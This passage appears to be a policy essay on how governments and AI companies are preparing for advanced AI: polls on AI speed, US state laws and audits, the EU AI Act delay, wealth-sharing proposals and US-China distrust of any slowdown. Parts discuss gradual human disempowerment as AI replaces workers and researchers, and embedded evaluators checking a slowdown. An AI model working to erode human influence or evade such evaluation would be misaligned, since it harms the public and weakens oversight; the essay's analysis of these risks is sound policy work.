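| Civic oversight | Bowling Green's online discussion | Pilot | 2025, with a land-use plan due by the end of 2027 | Hard to trace the votes in the result |

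Human-decision requirements are less advanced than their lead in the table suggests. The EU wrote its main rule before today's chatbots existed and has postponed its newer one. The Utah pilot is meant to find out how far the state can safely reduce human review.

The most ambitious proposals concern wealth sharing, but governments have passed very little legislation on it. American voters have protected some local leverage over data centres, often because of concerns about electricity bills and water use, so this safeguard may disappear if a developer solves those problems. In the civic oversight pilots, people have been asked what they want, but officials don't have to act on the answers. If most people lost their jobs, none of the nine measures would guarantee them an income or a veto.

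### Public concern and the speed of AI

Public concern about AI is already widespread in the United States. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

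These polls give politicians good reason to think that voters would accept some slowdown, but less evidence of what voters would want to do with the time. People who fear extinction, fear for their jobs or dislike fake videos can all answer "too fast", yet each concern needs a different law. The answer also doesn't show how much delay in new medicines or loss of economic growth people would accept in exchange for a slowdown.

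Meanwhile, AI has been improving faster. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% seven months earlier, in March.

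Illinois will begin its audits about 18 months after its governor signed the law. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project says AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If such AI does arrive then, the first audits will examine companies where people no longer lead the research. If Ege Erdil is right that full automation will come around 2040, legislators will have time to learn from several rounds of audits and amend the law.

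### Ordinary delay or complacency

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and companies have had about a year to prepare for it. Laws take time because legislators need to hold hearings, agencies need to hire staff, and companies need to learn the rules, so a delay with an end date is not necessarily a sign of complacency.

Complacency is a more plausible explanation when legislators know about a danger and have a workable proposal, but neither act on it nor explain why they are waiting. Complacency can also follow a justified delay. The EU postponed most of the AI Act's high-risk duties by 16 months, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. The postponement will look like ordinary delay if the standards are ready by December 2027, but it will be fair to call officials complacent if they let the time pass and postpone the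 duties again.

By this standard, governments and companies have done worse on wealth than on accidents. Most of the preparation for new taxes that Korinek and Lockwood recommend would be useful even if AI fell short of expectations, so uncertainty is a poor reason not to start. It is a stronger argument against enacting a large dividend, although legislators would not have to choose between forecasts if the payment rose automatically as labour's share of income fell.

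The record on leverage is harder to judge because few people have proposed anything specific. A legislature can't be blamed for not adopting measures that nobody has proposed, but it can at least ask what people would still be able to withhold if AI did their jobs, which none of the three state laws requires.

### Whether the record is encouraging

Governments have moved quickly by historical standards. California enacted SB 53 less than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, while children in Britain's factories waited 49 years for inspectors. Obernolte and Trahan turned a discussion draft into a bill in seven weeks. The laws also create registers of AI companies, reporting duties and outside auditors, which later safeguards could use. For example, an auditor that examines a company's safety might later check its tax returns or count the jobs its systems replace.

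The companies' support is also encouraging, since industries usually resist limits on their main product. So far, it seems to have cost them little. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the waiting period and the training delay. The rise may mean that caution can be good for business, which would give other companies a reason to copy it. It may equally mean that investors expected the measures to make little difference, as Lifland's estimates suggest.

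The discouraging facts are more relevant to gradual disempowerment. None of the three state laws requires a company to slow down, and the waiting period Anthropic adopted is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei proposed for everyone. Even a real slowdown in training would leave employers free to replace staff with existing models. The speed of the early laws is good evidence that governments can respond to a danger they can picture, such as a cyberattack, but weak evidence that they will act on a gradual loss of influence that benefits many of the companies and officials they would have to regulate.

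International suspicion could also shorten whatever time people have. In September, Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought it would let China catch up, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. China's foreign ministry responded to American calls for a slowdown by condemning "fearmongering". Its suspicion is understandable, because Amodei asks for cooperation with China while calling a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and supporting limits on the chips China can buy. In November, the two presidents spoke in friendlier terms about joint guardrails, but neither committed his country to a slower pace.

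The Chinese government could not rely on an American slowdown unless it could verify it. Embedded evaluators might eventually provide some of the evidence it would need, but most of the best evidence in METR's report on Anthropic is redacted.
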